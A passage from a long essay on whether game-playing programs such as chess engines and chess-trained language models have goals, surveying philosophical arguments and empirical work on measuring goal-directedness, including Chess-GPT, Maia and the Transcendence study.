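The argument from instructions is weaker. One reader commented on the post that following instructions at a low level could be agency at a higher one, and another asked whether brains do anything fundamentally different from computation. McDermott's point about neurons applies here too. If mechanical steps at a low level ruled out wants at a higher one, people would have no wants either, unless brains do something that computers cannot. Fortnow does not say what that might be.

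However, not every process that maximises a number wants something. McCarthy (1987), a founder of AI who sided with its "boosters", compared AI to linear programming in a draft review of Haugeland's book *Artificial Intelligence*. Linear programming is a method for finding the largest or smallest value of a formula within given limits. Few people would say that a computer using it to find the cheapest delivery schedule wants to save money. If B's search does involve a want, there must be more to it than picking the highest number.

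### Whether learning makes a difference

This view mostly treats hand-coded and learned play alike. Searle's point applies to anything people make, and a trained network runs on instructions just as Shannon's program does. *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019) notes that Deep Blue and AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, have radically different architectures, and reexamines Searle's Chinese room argument, among others, in light of recent AI. In Searle's thought experiment, someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. The same person could do a trained network's arithmetic by hand and choose good Go moves without knowing that it was a game. Training would change the rules in the book, but the person following them would still not understand Go.

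Fortnow treats training as a reason against attributing goals to an AI. If an AI seems to pursue a goal, he writes, this is "a property of its training and not evidence of independent agency". For a hand-coded program, the equivalent would be a property of its programming. But a property that came from training can still belong to the program, just as a dog that learned to fetch really does fetch. On theories like Butlin's, a system gets its goal by learning from outcomes, so training is a reason to attribute one. Fortnow may be stressing the word "independent", meaning that the goal is derived. If so, Dennett's robot is a reply to him as well.

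*Deep Blue, human intelligence and AI*, an email discussion on Humanist, quotes a text that reports Murray Campbell of the Deep Blue team as saying there was "no psychology at work" in the machine. The text adds that Deep Blue did not learn about its opponent as it played, which may hint that learning matters to whether a program has a mind. But Kasparov was supposed to gain an advantage from this, so the writer may have been describing a weakness rather than setting a condition for having a mind.

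Dretske is the clearest example of a sceptic who thinks learning matters. According to Dennett, he approved of Searle's attack on AI and held that even the most sophisticated computers lacked something essential to rational agents. Yet he told Dennett that people could in principle build an artefact that acquired original intentionality by learning from its surroundings, though it could not have it when first built. By that standard, a hand-coded chess program has only the functions its makers assigned, while AlphaZero at least had the opportunity to acquire some of its own.

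Fodor objected that Dretske needs a sharp line between the period when a state is acquiring its meaning and the period when the meaning is fixed. For an animal any such line looks arbitrary, but many chess programs have something close to one, because engineers stop updating the weights on a definite day. Dennett's objection is harder to answer here. He argued that if trial and error within one lifetime can give a state its function, then trial and error over the history of a species should be able to do the same for innate states. Engineers who keep a change to a hand-coded program only if the program then wins more test games are also using trial and error. Dretske would need to explain why this does not give the program's states a function if AlphaZero's training does.

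### What the refusal costs

Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, offer a rule for describing games without speaking of goals. They say writers should describe what people use a system to do and what it is good for, instead of what it does or is good at. They argue that putting the system "in the driver's seat" hides the people who are responsible for it. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, make a related complaint about words such as "agent", which carry both a narrow technical meaning and a human-like one.

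Suppose that Black's king is on the back row, shut in by its own pawns, and that only a rook guards the row. White has a queen with a rook behind it on an open file. A search program playing White moves the queen to the back row, giving check. Black has to take it with the rook, and White's rook takes back and gives mate. A commentator would say, "White gave up its queen because it wanted to mate with its rook." A paraphrase without goals might go like this:

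People used a program to choose White's moves. The program's search scored the positions each legal move could lead to. A queen move left Black with one legal reply, after which a rook move led to a position with the highest score the scoring rule gives. No other move had as high a worst-case score, so the program output the queen move.

This paraphrase is accurate and gives more detail about how the program works, but it is five times as long. A reader who does not know that the highest number marks checkmate will miss the point of the sacrifice. Mentioning checkmate identifies the outcome that the program's choices favour, and anyone who uses "want" only for such steering will think that the paraphrase then describes a want. The paraphrase is also true only of programs that search. The commentator's sentence could also describe a person or a network that plays without search, but each would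 need a new paraphrase. For the network, an accurate paraphrase might be only that this move received the highest estimate, which leaves out the mate and the rook. Dennett similarly argued that people can describe natural selection without talk of purposes, but at an "enormous cost of cumbersomeness" and with a loss of generality.

Describing a program's mechanism instead of what it wants sometimes corrects a mistake. Beginners often bring out the queen and a bishop to threaten mate on the pawn beside the enemy king. When Black blocks the queen's line with a pawn, White moves the queen and threatens the same mate from another square. A spectator who sees a program do this may say that it wants that mate and is trying again. But a minimax search assumes that Black will reply well, so a move gains no value from the chance that Black will overlook the threat. The program chose both moves for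 the positions they lead to after a good reply, and it may have kept no record of the first threat.

McCarthy compromised by using quotation marks. He described a position in checkers where one king can hold two enemy pieces against the edge of the board, which may decide the game 30 moves later. He wrote that Samuel's program "would like" to advance the two pieces, but that its evaluation function does not give this a high priority. The phrase conveys a weak preference in two words, and the quotation marks signal that it should not be taken too seriously, without indicating which part to discount.

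Bender and Inie's rule has another problem when a program plays itself. They ask who is using the system and what for. In AlphaZero's training games, DeepMind used the program on both sides to produce data, and presumably nobody there wanted White to beat Black in any particular game. If White gave up its queen for mate, the commentator's sentence could not be an indirect way of saying that some person wanted White to win. DeepMind did want each side's moves to aim at a win for that side, but saying so again attributes an aim to the play itself.

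## Whether moves alone can show that a program has a goal

An opponent usually sees only a program's moves. In the stone game, where taking the last stone wins, programs A, B and C make the same moves, so an opponent cannot tell from ordinary games which of them searches for a win. Moves may still show whether a goal explains the play better than a mechanical rule does. Several groups of researchers have tried to calculate this, but others doubt that any calculation can settle it.

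### Goals and mechanical rules as rival explanations

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, use Bayes' rule to compare two families of descriptions. A "device" description maps inputs straight to outputs, for example "when there is a wall in front, turn right". An "agent" description names something to maximise and assumes that the system mostly picks the best action for it. An observer who starts by giving each family a probability of one half, and then sees actions y in situations x, should conclude that

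P(agent | y, x) = M_g(y | x) / (M_g(y | x) + M_d(y | x))

Here M_g is the probability of those actions averaged over all the goals the observer considers, and M_d is the same average over the devices.

The agent may make mistakes. It picks a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, and the method averages over all values of ε from 0 to 1. If every situation offers m actions of which one is best, and the system chose the best action k times out of T, the likelihood under the goal is

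1/(T + 1) × 1/C(T, k) × (1/(m − 1))^(T − k)

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to pick k items from T. A device may have any habit in each situation it can tell apart. If one such situation came up n times, and the system took the various actions n₁, n₂, … times, the likelihood for that situation is

(m − 1)! × n₁! × n₂! × … / (n + m − 1)!

and the device's total likelihood is the product over all situations.

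Orseau and colleagues tested their method for telling agents from devices on a triangle moving through a grid with four coloured balloons. They defined a device as something that could react only to the cell in front of it and its own last action. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the method classed it as a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 that it was an agent. It was still classed as an agent when it took 66 steps to a balloon it could have reached in 36. When it made a hundred random moves, the probability that it was a device was 0.92.

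By this standard, a program can look like an agent without doing any search. Orseau and colleagues mention AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go at a high level on its own. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at the game of go" is very short. But this comparison makes the goal description look simpler than it is, because the sentence predicts a move only with the help of something that can find good Go moves, which its length doesn't include. In the grid experiments, too, the researchers worked out the best routes beforehand and didn't count them as part of the agent description.

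### Ten moves in the stone game

Suppose a program plays one move from each of ten piles, which hold 5, 6, 7, 9, 10, 11, 13, 14, 15 and 17 stones. Each pile allows three moves, and exactly one of them wins. Piles of 8, 12 and 16 are left out because every move from them loses to a perfect opponent, so the program's choice would give no evidence about its goal. The observer considers only one goal, taking the last stone.

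If the program makes all ten winning moves, the likelihood under the goal is 1/11. Under a device model that treats each pile size as a separate situation, each situation occurs only once and every move has a probability of 1/3, so the likelihood is (1/3)^10, or 1 in 59,049. The probability that the program has the goal is then about 0.9998.

A program that always takes one stone makes the winning move from only four of these piles (5, 9, 13 and 17). The likelihood of its moves under the goal is then 1/11 × 1/210 × (1/2)^6, about 1 in 148,000, and the goal's probability drops to 0.29. A device model that ignores the pile would capture the program's constant choice. The likelihood under that model is 1/66, which reduces the goal's probability to less than 0.0005.

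Better mechanical descriptions also weaken the case for the perfect player. Suppose the device reacts to the remainder when the pile is divided by four. Remainder 1 comes up four times, and remainders 2 and 3 three times each. The program always makes the same move for a given remainder, so the likelihood is 1/15 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/1,500, and the probability of the goal is about 0.993. Now suppose the device follows program A's exact rule, with the same allowance for error as the agent. Its likelihood is 1/11, and the probability of the goal falls to 0.5. More moves from such piles would not change this, because the two descriptions always predict the same move.

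The conclusion therefore depends on which mechanical descriptions the observer considers. Arguably, only someone who has already solved the game would think of A's rule. An observer who hasn't might consider all 27 ways of assigning a move to each of the three remainders and give them equal weight, with the same allowance for error. The goal then has a probability of about 0.96. But the goal was also chosen with the game in mind, and it would lose some of its advantage if the observer divided its weight among other goals too.

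Orseau and colleagues considered counting every possible program as a device and giving shorter programs more weight. Because some of those programs are planners, any agent can also be described as a device, and this description is longer than the goal-based one by at most the length of a general planner. The advantage of the goal-based description therefore has a fixed limit. The researchers suggest also penalising programs that take long to run, and they call the resulting probability subjective because it depends on the observer's knowledge and abilities.

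### Comparing a goal with guesswork

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds on Dennett's view to propose a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It calculates how much better a goal predicts behaviour than random guessing does. It does not compare the goal's predictions with those of a mechanical explanation.

To allow for weak players, they build a model for each level of skill. Of all the ways of playing that reach a given average result, the model is the most random one, so it assumes as little as possible beyond the goal. The measure uses whichever model predicts the behaviour best. For a single choice among m actions,

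score = average of [log q(a | s) − log(1/m)]

where q(a | s) is the probability the model gave to the action the system actually took in situation s. With several choices in a row, the scores add up.

The paper's example is a mouse that can go left or right and finds cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best model also gives that move a probability of 80%. The average log probability is −0.50, against −0.69 for guessing, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options.

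Suppose the winning move from each of the ten piles in the stone game counts as 1 and every other move counts as 0. A perfect player scores log 3, or 1.10, per move. A player that finds the winning move 80% of the time scores 0.46, and one that always takes a single stone scores 0.01. Programs A, B and C all score 1.10 because the measure depends only on their moves.

A program that always avoids the winning move scores 0.41. MacDermott and colleagues point out that their measure can rate playing to lose as highly as playing to win when exactly one action is worst. Here two moves lose from each pile, so the losing player is harder to predict. They take the measure to show how unlikely a result is to be an accident, and suggest adding a minus sign for anyone who wants to mark failure. The Bayesian method also allows for an agent that errs every time, so it gives a probability of 0.84 that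 the consistent loser is an agent whose goal is to win rather than the pile-by-pile device.

If a program consistently plays losing moves, the moves alone can't show whether it wants to lose and plans perfectly, or wants to win and plans perversely. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that nobody can infer what a person values from behaviour without assumptions about how the person plans. The natural assumption about a program is that it plans reasonably well, which would mean that this one wants to lose.

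The measure is also lower for easy goals. In one experiment, an agent crossed a grid to reach a target beside a cliff. When the researchers widened the target from one square to three, a perfect agent's score fell from 37.8 to 16.8, because many more routes would have reached it. Beating a poor chess opponent is weak evidence of a goal for the same reason.

A theorem in the same paper limits what the measure can show about what program A might want. Suppose that once we know the pile a move leaves, knowing the move doesn't help us predict the winner any better. Then the program must score at least as high on goal-directedness towards some preference about the pile as towards any preference about the winner. The measure therefore can't show that a player wants to take the last stone rather than to leave multiples of four.

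### Some goal fits any behaviour

A program that always takes one stone can be said to want to take one stone, and it succeeds every time. If such goals are allowed, every consistent program pursues one perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues concede that any policy without randomness gets the highest possible score if its goal may refer to its own actions.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, attribute to a system both a goal and an environment it "believes" it is in. The attribution is permissible if the system's behaviour gives the best chance, in that environment, of succeeding at least once. They prove that a behaviour is the only best one for some goal and environment exactly when it involves no randomness. For a program that plays without randomness, one can attribute the belief that any departure from what it actually does would permanently destroy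 its chance of success. The result holds even for an observer who knows how the system would respond to every possible input, so collecting more games would not help.

Beliefs and goals are also hard to separate in this framework. For example, a chess player might need one win from two games and have to start the second before learning the result of the first. She should play the second as if she had lost the first, because it matters only if she did. An observer who saw only her moves could permissibly conclude that she believes she lost the first game.

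If a program values every outcome equally, any move it makes is optimal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that no single experiment can rule out such indifference. A method guaranteed to recognise it would misjudge some programs that do have preferences, because an indifferent program may happen to act just as they do.

MacDermott and colleagues reply by measuring only goals defined in terms of outcomes, leaving out the program's own actions. If the only goals allowed concern who gets the last stone, the program that always takes one stone scores almost nothing. They add that one could instead penalise complicated goals.

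The Bayesian method can apply such a penalty. There are 59,049 possible lists of one move for each of the ten piles, and each list could be a goal. If the observer gives all these goals equal weight, the average likelihood of any ten moves is 1 in 59,049, the same as for the pile-by-pile device, so having a goal and being such a device each get a probability of 0.5. Some trivial goal fits any ten moves, but the whole group does not favor any set of moves over another, whereas the single goal of taking the last stone predicts all ten moves.

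I find this a good answer to the claim that some goal can always be found to fit a program's moves, but it requires judging which goals are simple or natural. McGregor and colleagues admit that their framework offers no way to tell which attributions are better, though they suspect that the trivial ones are rarely if ever useful. In chess, at least, the judgement is not hard, because the rules already single out checkmate.

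### Whether the program would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) criticises Orseau and colleagues for considering only what a system actually does. It gives the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, though nobody would say the rock is trying to block it. The paper proposes that agents are systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that learns its customers have become more sensitive to price will probably change its prices, but the rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

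To test this, an experimenter changes how actions lead to outcomes and checks whether the system changes how it chooses. The system needs some way to learn about the change, such as repeated trials. Kenton and colleagues describe a mouse that slips the wrong way on ice a quarter of the time. If the ice became so slippery that the mouse usually slipped the wrong way, and the mouse knew this, it would set off away from the cheese in order to reach it.

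Suppose the move that took three stones in the stone game now takes four, for both players. A player then wins by leaving a multiple of three. With five stones left, the only winning move is to take two. A program that still leaves multiples of four takes one, and its opponent takes the remaining four and wins.

As with the earlier change of rules, A, B and C all fail at first, but B takes two stones once someone gives it the new rule. The table compares the programs when left alone, when given the new rule and when made again. It includes program D, which learned the stone game from wins and losses.

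| Program | Left alone | Given the new rule | Made again for the new game |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, hand-coded rule | Does not adapt | Cannot use it | Adapts if the programmer solves the game |
| B, search | Does not adapt | Adapts | Adapts |
| C, trained on records | Does not adapt | Cannot use it | Adapts if experts supply new games |
| D, trained on results, weights fixed | Does not adapt | Cannot use it | Adapts by playing |

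Kenton and colleagues apply the same test to thermostats and to programs trained by reward, asking whether a system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. If a heater started to cool the room, an existing thermostat would carry on as before, so it isn't an agent by this test, although its designers would have built it differently had they known. A trained policy with fixed weights generally isn't an agent either, but the policy together with its training is. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. This test of behaviour therefore depends partly on a program's history.

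It is debatable whether giving B the new rule informs it or rebuilds it, and a critic could say that rewriting A's rule informs A in the same way. But B's new rule describes the game, while rewriting A's rule specifies which moves to play.

The test can also separate means from ends. The mouse would stop adjusting to the ice if its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, so its position was only a means. In a variant of chess where mobility didn't help a player win, a program using Shannon's formula would still adjust its play to increase its mobility. Considered apart from its programmer, the program would count as valuing mobility for its own sake.

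MacDermott and colleagues object that the test depends on how the experimenter draws the causal model. The same mouse can pass or fail depending on whether the model includes separate variables for how its world works. The test also gives only a yes or a no. But they accept that their own measure can count a coincidental goal as a true one, and that testing under changed conditions might fix this.

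### Tables of perfect moves

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to everything anyone might say in a conversation of limited length. Its makers thought of all the replies, and the machine only looks them up. Block argued that it could converse as well as a person without any intelligence of its own. Similarly, a program that only looks up perfect moves in a table would play as well as one that plans its moves.

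Chess has real tables of this sort, called endgame tablebases, which cover all positions with up to seven pieces, kings included. Their makers computed them backwards from finished positions such as checkmates, and some of the wins take more than 500 moves against the best defence. The tables generally store results rather than moves, so a program using one looks up the positions that its legal moves lead to and picks the best result. Like program B, it compares numbers that stand for outcomes. A program using a table of moves would not do this, but an opponent could not tell which kind of table was in use.

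The Bayesian method gives an awkward result for a program that stores a separate move for each of the ten piles, which is exactly what the pile-by-pile device model describes. If all ten stored moves win, the method still assigns a probability of 0.9998 to the program having the goal, because a table filled in at random would contain ten winning moves only once in 59,049 times. The moves are good evidence that something aimed at winning, but that may have been whoever filled in the table. Kenton and colleagues' test also points to the table's makers, since they can adapt and the table can't.

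Another reply is that no table could hold the whole of chess, so a program that plays well in positions nobody has seen must produce its moves from something far more compact. This rules out Block's kind of machine for ordinary chess, but not something like program A, a compact rule with nothing inside it that represents winning. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) likewise observes that systems with the same outward behaviour can differ greatly inside, and that behaviour can also mislead in the other direction, because the best poker player may still lose through bad luck.

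### Whether there is an objective measure

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. In their view, a score measures only how well a system fits the formal model someone chose for it.

Their main reason is that goals have no natural level of detail. A tennis player may want to win the match, win it by a certain margin, or win it within a certain time, and the same play may fit all three. They also describe a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it turns, so nobody can tell whether it is seeking the black hole or wandering at random. A pile of eight stones is similar, because the best player and a random one both lose against a perfect opponent.

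They also complain that causal models like MacDermott and colleagues' treat everything outside the agent as chance. When two mice compete for the same cheese, each has to consider what the other will do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious problem for chess, which always has an opponent. We can assume perfect replies in the stone game, but in most chess positions nobody can calculate the perfect move, so an observer has to rely on another strong program's evaluation of which moves are aimed at winning.

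Rajcic and Søgaard do not think that looking inside a network solves the problem. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two sorting tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They argue that networks can realise the same goal in so many ways that most pairs of goals become indistinguishable. However, the test was hard because two networks can do the same task with very different weights. What a network computes as it runs may be easier to interpret.

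Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, had more success with activations. They define a policy's goal-directedness as the probability of getting that policy by solving for a random reward, divided by the probability of getting it by picking a policy at random. They also compare sparse rewards, as when a chess program learns only from final results, with dense ones. As stand-ins for the two, they trained versions of a language model on either one word-piece per text or all of them. A classifier could use the activations to distinguish the versions, even on a second set of mathematics problems. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that the classifier detects sparse training, and that Xu and Rivera only assume such training gives a model a goal.

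They are right that every measure needs choices from outside the data, and some researchers on the other side agree. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether a system is an agent depends on a "reference frame", which includes a decision about what counts as meaningful pursuit of a goal. Kenton and colleagues found that one learning program could correctly be described as containing either two agents or one. In a detailed model, one part follows advice and another tries to give accurate advice, while in a coarser model the whole program is a single agent that seeks reward.

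But a result that depends on a choice need not be arbitrary once the choice is made. Anyone who compares the goal of taking the last stone with the remainder model will get 0.993 for ten winning moves. Further experiments can also distinguish between goals that fit the same games, as changing the rules distinguishes B from A. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures may be useful, provided researchers state their assumptions and use them in suitable settings, but they reject the idea that the score reveals a property of the program alone.

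### Moves together with internal evidence

A player who makes a bad move may not want to win, or may have misread the board. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations by studying a model's behaviour and probing its activations. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, a text map of a maze and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time.

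The model chose good moves less often as mazes grew larger and walls denser. Rotating or mirroring a maze made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to how particular maps looked. It was also reliable when it had to fetch a key to open a door. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its bad moves went towards the key. Someone judging only by its moves might conclude that it had a second goal. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

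They then used probes to reconstruct the map that the model seemed to be using. The probes identified around 70% of the squares correctly and usually placed the model and its goal close to their true positions. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the reconstructed map. The researchers take this as evidence that many failures came from an inaccurate map rather than the lack of a goal. The figure probably overstates how many errors the map explains, because there are only four possible moves and two of them often lead towards the goal, so some wrong moves will be right on a mistaken map by chance.

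The evidence that the model used this map is weaker. The researchers replaced some of its activations with ones from a maze in which the goal or the model's position had moved. Its choices changed only when they did this in every layer at once, and only at the text of the maze or just before the answer. Changing a single layer where the probes had read the map had no effect. The model may therefore carry the map at those places without using it there to choose a move. The researchers also took the goal from the instructions they had written, and assessed how well the moves served it given what the model seemed to believe about the maze.

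## Whether a program trained on game records plays to win or plays like its sources

In the stone game, program C learned from experts who never made an avoidable mistake, so copying its sources and playing to win lead to the same moves. Records of real games are full of mistakes, and a program that learns from them may copy the mistakes or avoid them.

In *Decoding Chess Mastery*, Davis and Sukthankar (2024) studied a small language model that other researchers had trained on human chess games. The model predicts the next move from the moves so far and was never given the rules. Davis and Sukthankar write that it "does not play to win" and only anticipates the most likely next move. They add that it plays stronger moves when the game so far looks like skilled play, and weaker moves otherwise. They present both claims as consequences of its training and do not test them in games.

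How a network was trained does not settle whether it plays to win or plays like its sources. Training determines which moves a network learns to predict, but not how it predicts them. AlphaZero's network also learns by predicting moves, specifically those its own search favoured, and that is no reason to deny that AlphaZero plays to win. Davis and Sukthankar themselves suggest that the last five of their model's twelve layers probably help with long-term strategy. It is hard to see what that strategy would be for if the model's play had no aim.

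On the opposing view, a network can learn to aim at winning by predicting the moves of people who want to win. Someone who tries to guess a friend's next chess move will usually look for a good move. A network that has to guess millions of such moves may likewise learn to work out which moves would win.

In 2020, commenters on Slate Star Codex's *A Very Unlikely Chess Game*, a blog post about a chess-playing version of GPT-2, argued about whether the program was trying to win. One wrote that it was "just guessing how the game will continue". Another asked, "How would you tell the two apart?" A third answered that a program trying to win would get better at winning, while GPT-2 would always play like its data. But this test only works for programs that are still learning, since AlphaZero doesn't get better either once its training is finished.

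### What each view predicts

The two views make different predictions about some kinds of game.

| Situation | If the program plays like its sources | If the program plays to win |
|---|---|---|
| It learned from weak players | It repeats their usual mistakes | It avoids any mistake it is able to recognise |
| The position is strange | It plays like whoever usually gets into such positions | It plays as well as it can |
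| The opponent blunders | It may play worse, since blunders are typical of weak games | It takes advantage |

A mistake is little evidence that a program isn't playing to win, because weak players want to win too. Stronger evidence would be that the program had the skill to play better and didn't use it. Punishing a blunder is also little evidence that the program is playing to win, since the people in the records often punished blunders and an imitator would learn to do the same.

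### GPT-2 in unfamiliar positions

Shawn Presser trained the blog's GPT-2 program on games written out as text. Scott Alexander, the blog's author, played White against it and won, although he plays chess only once every couple of years. His weak opening moves happened to resemble a standard opening, and GPT-2 gave the standard replies. It then moved its queen to a square from which a queen often gives check along a diagonal to the white king's starting square. Alexander's king had already moved, and his queen, which stood there instead, captured the black queen without losing anything in return.

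Noever and colleagues found a similar weakness in their version of GPT-2, which played well early in the game and worse later. About 10% of its moves were illegal, and their software filtered these out.

This looks like imitation that fails when the game reaches positions that aren't in the records. But GPT-2 was given only a list of moves, and it may have lost its queen because it had the pieces' positions wrong. Ruling this out requires a program known to track the position correctly.

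### Skill that Chess-GPT does not use

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two networks only to predict the next character in the text of 16 million human games from Lichess. The larger one, with 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time. It scored 64% against the weakest level of Stockfish 16, rated roughly 1300, with a draw counting as half a win. In a sample of 100 games, every one had diverged from all the games in the training data by the tenth turn, so the network was not replaying stored games.

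The network, which Karvonen calls Chess-GPT, keeps track of the position. Probes on the larger network's activations correctly identified the contents of 99.6% of squares. Karvonen also erased a piece from the network's internal representation of the board while leaving the text of the game unchanged. This raised the share of its moves that would be legal on a board without that piece from 40.5% to 92%.

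The network also estimates how good the players are. A probe could tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network. This estimate helps the network predict moves, because strong and weak players make different ones. It would be much less useful to a program that only looked for the best move.

Karvonen then tested whether the estimate affects play. He took the average activations in 2,000 games between skilled players, subtracted the average in 2,000 games between weak ones, and so obtained a "skill vector" that he could add to the network's activations or subtract from them. The network played 5,000 games against Stockfish in each condition. Some games began normally and others began after 20 random moves. The table gives the larger network's scores. (The score without any change is higher than 64% because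 Karvonen limited Stockfish's thinking differently in this experiment.)

| Start of the game | Skill vector subtracted | No change | Skill vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 11.9% | 69.6% | 72.3% |
| After 20 random moves | 5.9% | 16.7% | 43.2% |

The random moves lowered the network's win rate by 53 percentage points, and adding the skill vector restored about half of that. The network could therefore play much better in these positions than it normally did. A person who wanted to win would have no reason to hold back like this, but a program that continues a game in the style of its players would, because random moves look like the work of very weak players. Karvonen's probe classified 99.4% of the games with random openings as low-skill. One of the blog's commenters had predicted something like this in 2020, writing that after a blunder GPT-2 might "guess that this must be a game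 between two blundering fools".

Adding the vector made little difference in normal games. The average player in the training data was rated 1690, above the network's own level, so the network was probably already playing about as well as it could. Subtracting the vector made it play far worse, but at least 98% of its moves were still legal, so the change had not simply broken the network.

Random openings don't make every match more even. Karvonen played two low levels of Stockfish against each other, and the stronger one scored 81.2% both with and without 20 random moves. This was a response to a reader who had suggested, under Karvonen's blog post *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, that random openings even out any match. The network's score also fell to 16.7%, whereas a more even match would have moved it towards 50%.

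Some of the drop probably comes from the network's unfamiliarity with the positions, since it had seen few like them in training. Even with the skill vector, it did much worse after random openings than in normal games. An underestimate of the players' skill can account for about half of the drop, and unfamiliarity may account for the rest.

The opposing view is consistent with part of this result. The network may work out which moves would win, then adjust its choice to the skill of the player it is predicting. Part of the network would then be directed at winning, but its final choice of move would be aimed at predicting the player.

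### Programs that copy people's mistakes

Maia is a family of chess networks designed to play like people. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young et al., 2020) describes nine versions, each trained on 12 million Lichess games between players in one 100-point rating band, from 1100 to 1900. Maia matched 46% to 53% of human moves, and each version did best on players at or near the level it was trained on.

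Programs built to win did worse at matching human moves, even when weakened. Versions of Stockfish that could search only a few moves ahead matched 33% to 41% of human moves, and all of them matched strong players better than weak ones. Leela reached at most 46%. So a weakened program that plays to win does not play much like a weak person, because it makes its mistakes in different positions.

Maia was also better than Leela at predicting people's errors, including serious blunders. When the researchers let Maia try out ten lines of play before each move, the share of human moves it matched fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. Searching ahead usually helps a program win, but it made Maia worse at what it was trained to do. Maia's network also predicts who will win, as AlphaZero's does, but without search that prediction has no effect on which move it plays.

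Imitating people and trying to win often lead to the same moves. The strongest version of Leela, which learned by playing for wins, chose the same move as the human player in nearly half of the positions. A program that copies human players will therefore make many good moves, and will steer towards a win to some extent in the behaviourist sense. It differs most clearly from a program that plays to win in positions where the human players made mistakes.

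*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the separate networks with a single one that receives the position and both players' ratings, whereas Chess-GPT had to estimate the players' skill from their moves. An operator can therefore request a weak or a strong player's move in the same position. The network matched 53.25% of moves on average, nearly two points more than the best of the earlier versions. In 27% of sampled positions, the probability it gave the correct move rose steadily with the player's rating, compared with 1% for the original Maia networks. So one network can contain the knowledge needed for a strong move and still give that move a low probability when the rating is low.

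Maia-2 may also change its move with the opponent's rating, because the people whose games it was trained on did so. People sometimes play more aggressively against weak opponents, which can be a good way to win, but the network would copy this habit even if it hurt the players' chances of winning.

*A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) called Maia the state of the art in predicting human moves, but pointed out that it does not explicitly model the thinking that leads people to their moves. Some prediction is possible with hardly any model of chess. In *Predicting Human Chess Moves*, Zhong, Huang and Greenberg (2025) trained simple statistical models on games from seven skill groups. Each model predicts a move from at most the previous four, without representing the board or the rules. By checking which model gave the highest probability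 to a game's first 16 moves, counting each side's moves separately, they identified the right skill group 31.7% of the time, compared with about 14% for guessing. A system like this can hardly be aiming at checkmate, since it has no way to determine where the kings are. Its success also means that an estimate of players' skill, like the one in Chess-GPT, does not by itself show that a network understands what wins.

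### Programs that outplay the people they learned from

A program trained on game records may become better than all its sources without trying to win. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks on the text of Lichess games, leaving out all players above a certain rating, and measured each network's strength in 300 games against Stockfish. The networks with limits of 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings of around 1500, but the network with a limit of 1500 failed to surpass its sources.

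The networks outplayed their sources only at low temperatures. Temperature is a setting that controls how a network chooses moves from its probabilities. At a temperature of 1, a network that gives a move a probability of 0.2 plays it a fifth of the time. Near 0, it almost always plays the most probable move.

An example shows why. Three players face the same position, which has one good move, and each of them finds it 40% of the time. The rest of the time, the first player makes bad move X, the second makes Y and the third makes Z. A network that imitates all three equally will give these probabilities:

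good move = (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.4

X = Y = Z = 0.6 / 3 = 0.2

At a temperature of 1, the network plays the good move 40% of the time, just as the players do. At a temperature near 0, it plays that move every time, as if by majority vote, because the players choose it more often than any one bad move. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under the assumptions of their model, a network sampling at a temperature of 1 can never do better than its best source.

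Averaging strengthens the mistakes that players share, although it removes the ones they make separately. If all three players prefer the same bad move, X, the network gives X a probability of 0.6 and always plays it at a low temperature. The network then does worse than any of the players, who sometimes find the good move. A program that played to win and could recognise the good move would not keep playing X.

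The measurements fit this account. Lowering the temperature of the network with the 1000 limit raised its chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, and by more than 5 in some positions. Most of the benefit came from a small number of positions, as expected if the network was avoiding occasional blunders. Zhang and colleagues also found that players below 1500 as a group varied less in their moves than players below 1000, which may be why the third network did not improve on its sources. They stress that their results are evidence that the networks removed errors, not that they found ideas no human expert could.

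The third network may simply have stopped where it did because a network of its size reaches a rating of about 1500 when it learns from game text, whoever played the games. All three networks had about 50 million parameters, and the two successful ones ended up near 1500. Karvonen's larger network was the same size and learned from stronger players. According to his blog post, it reached 1300 after a day of training and 1500 after a few more. These ratings come from different tests, however, so they are hard to compare.

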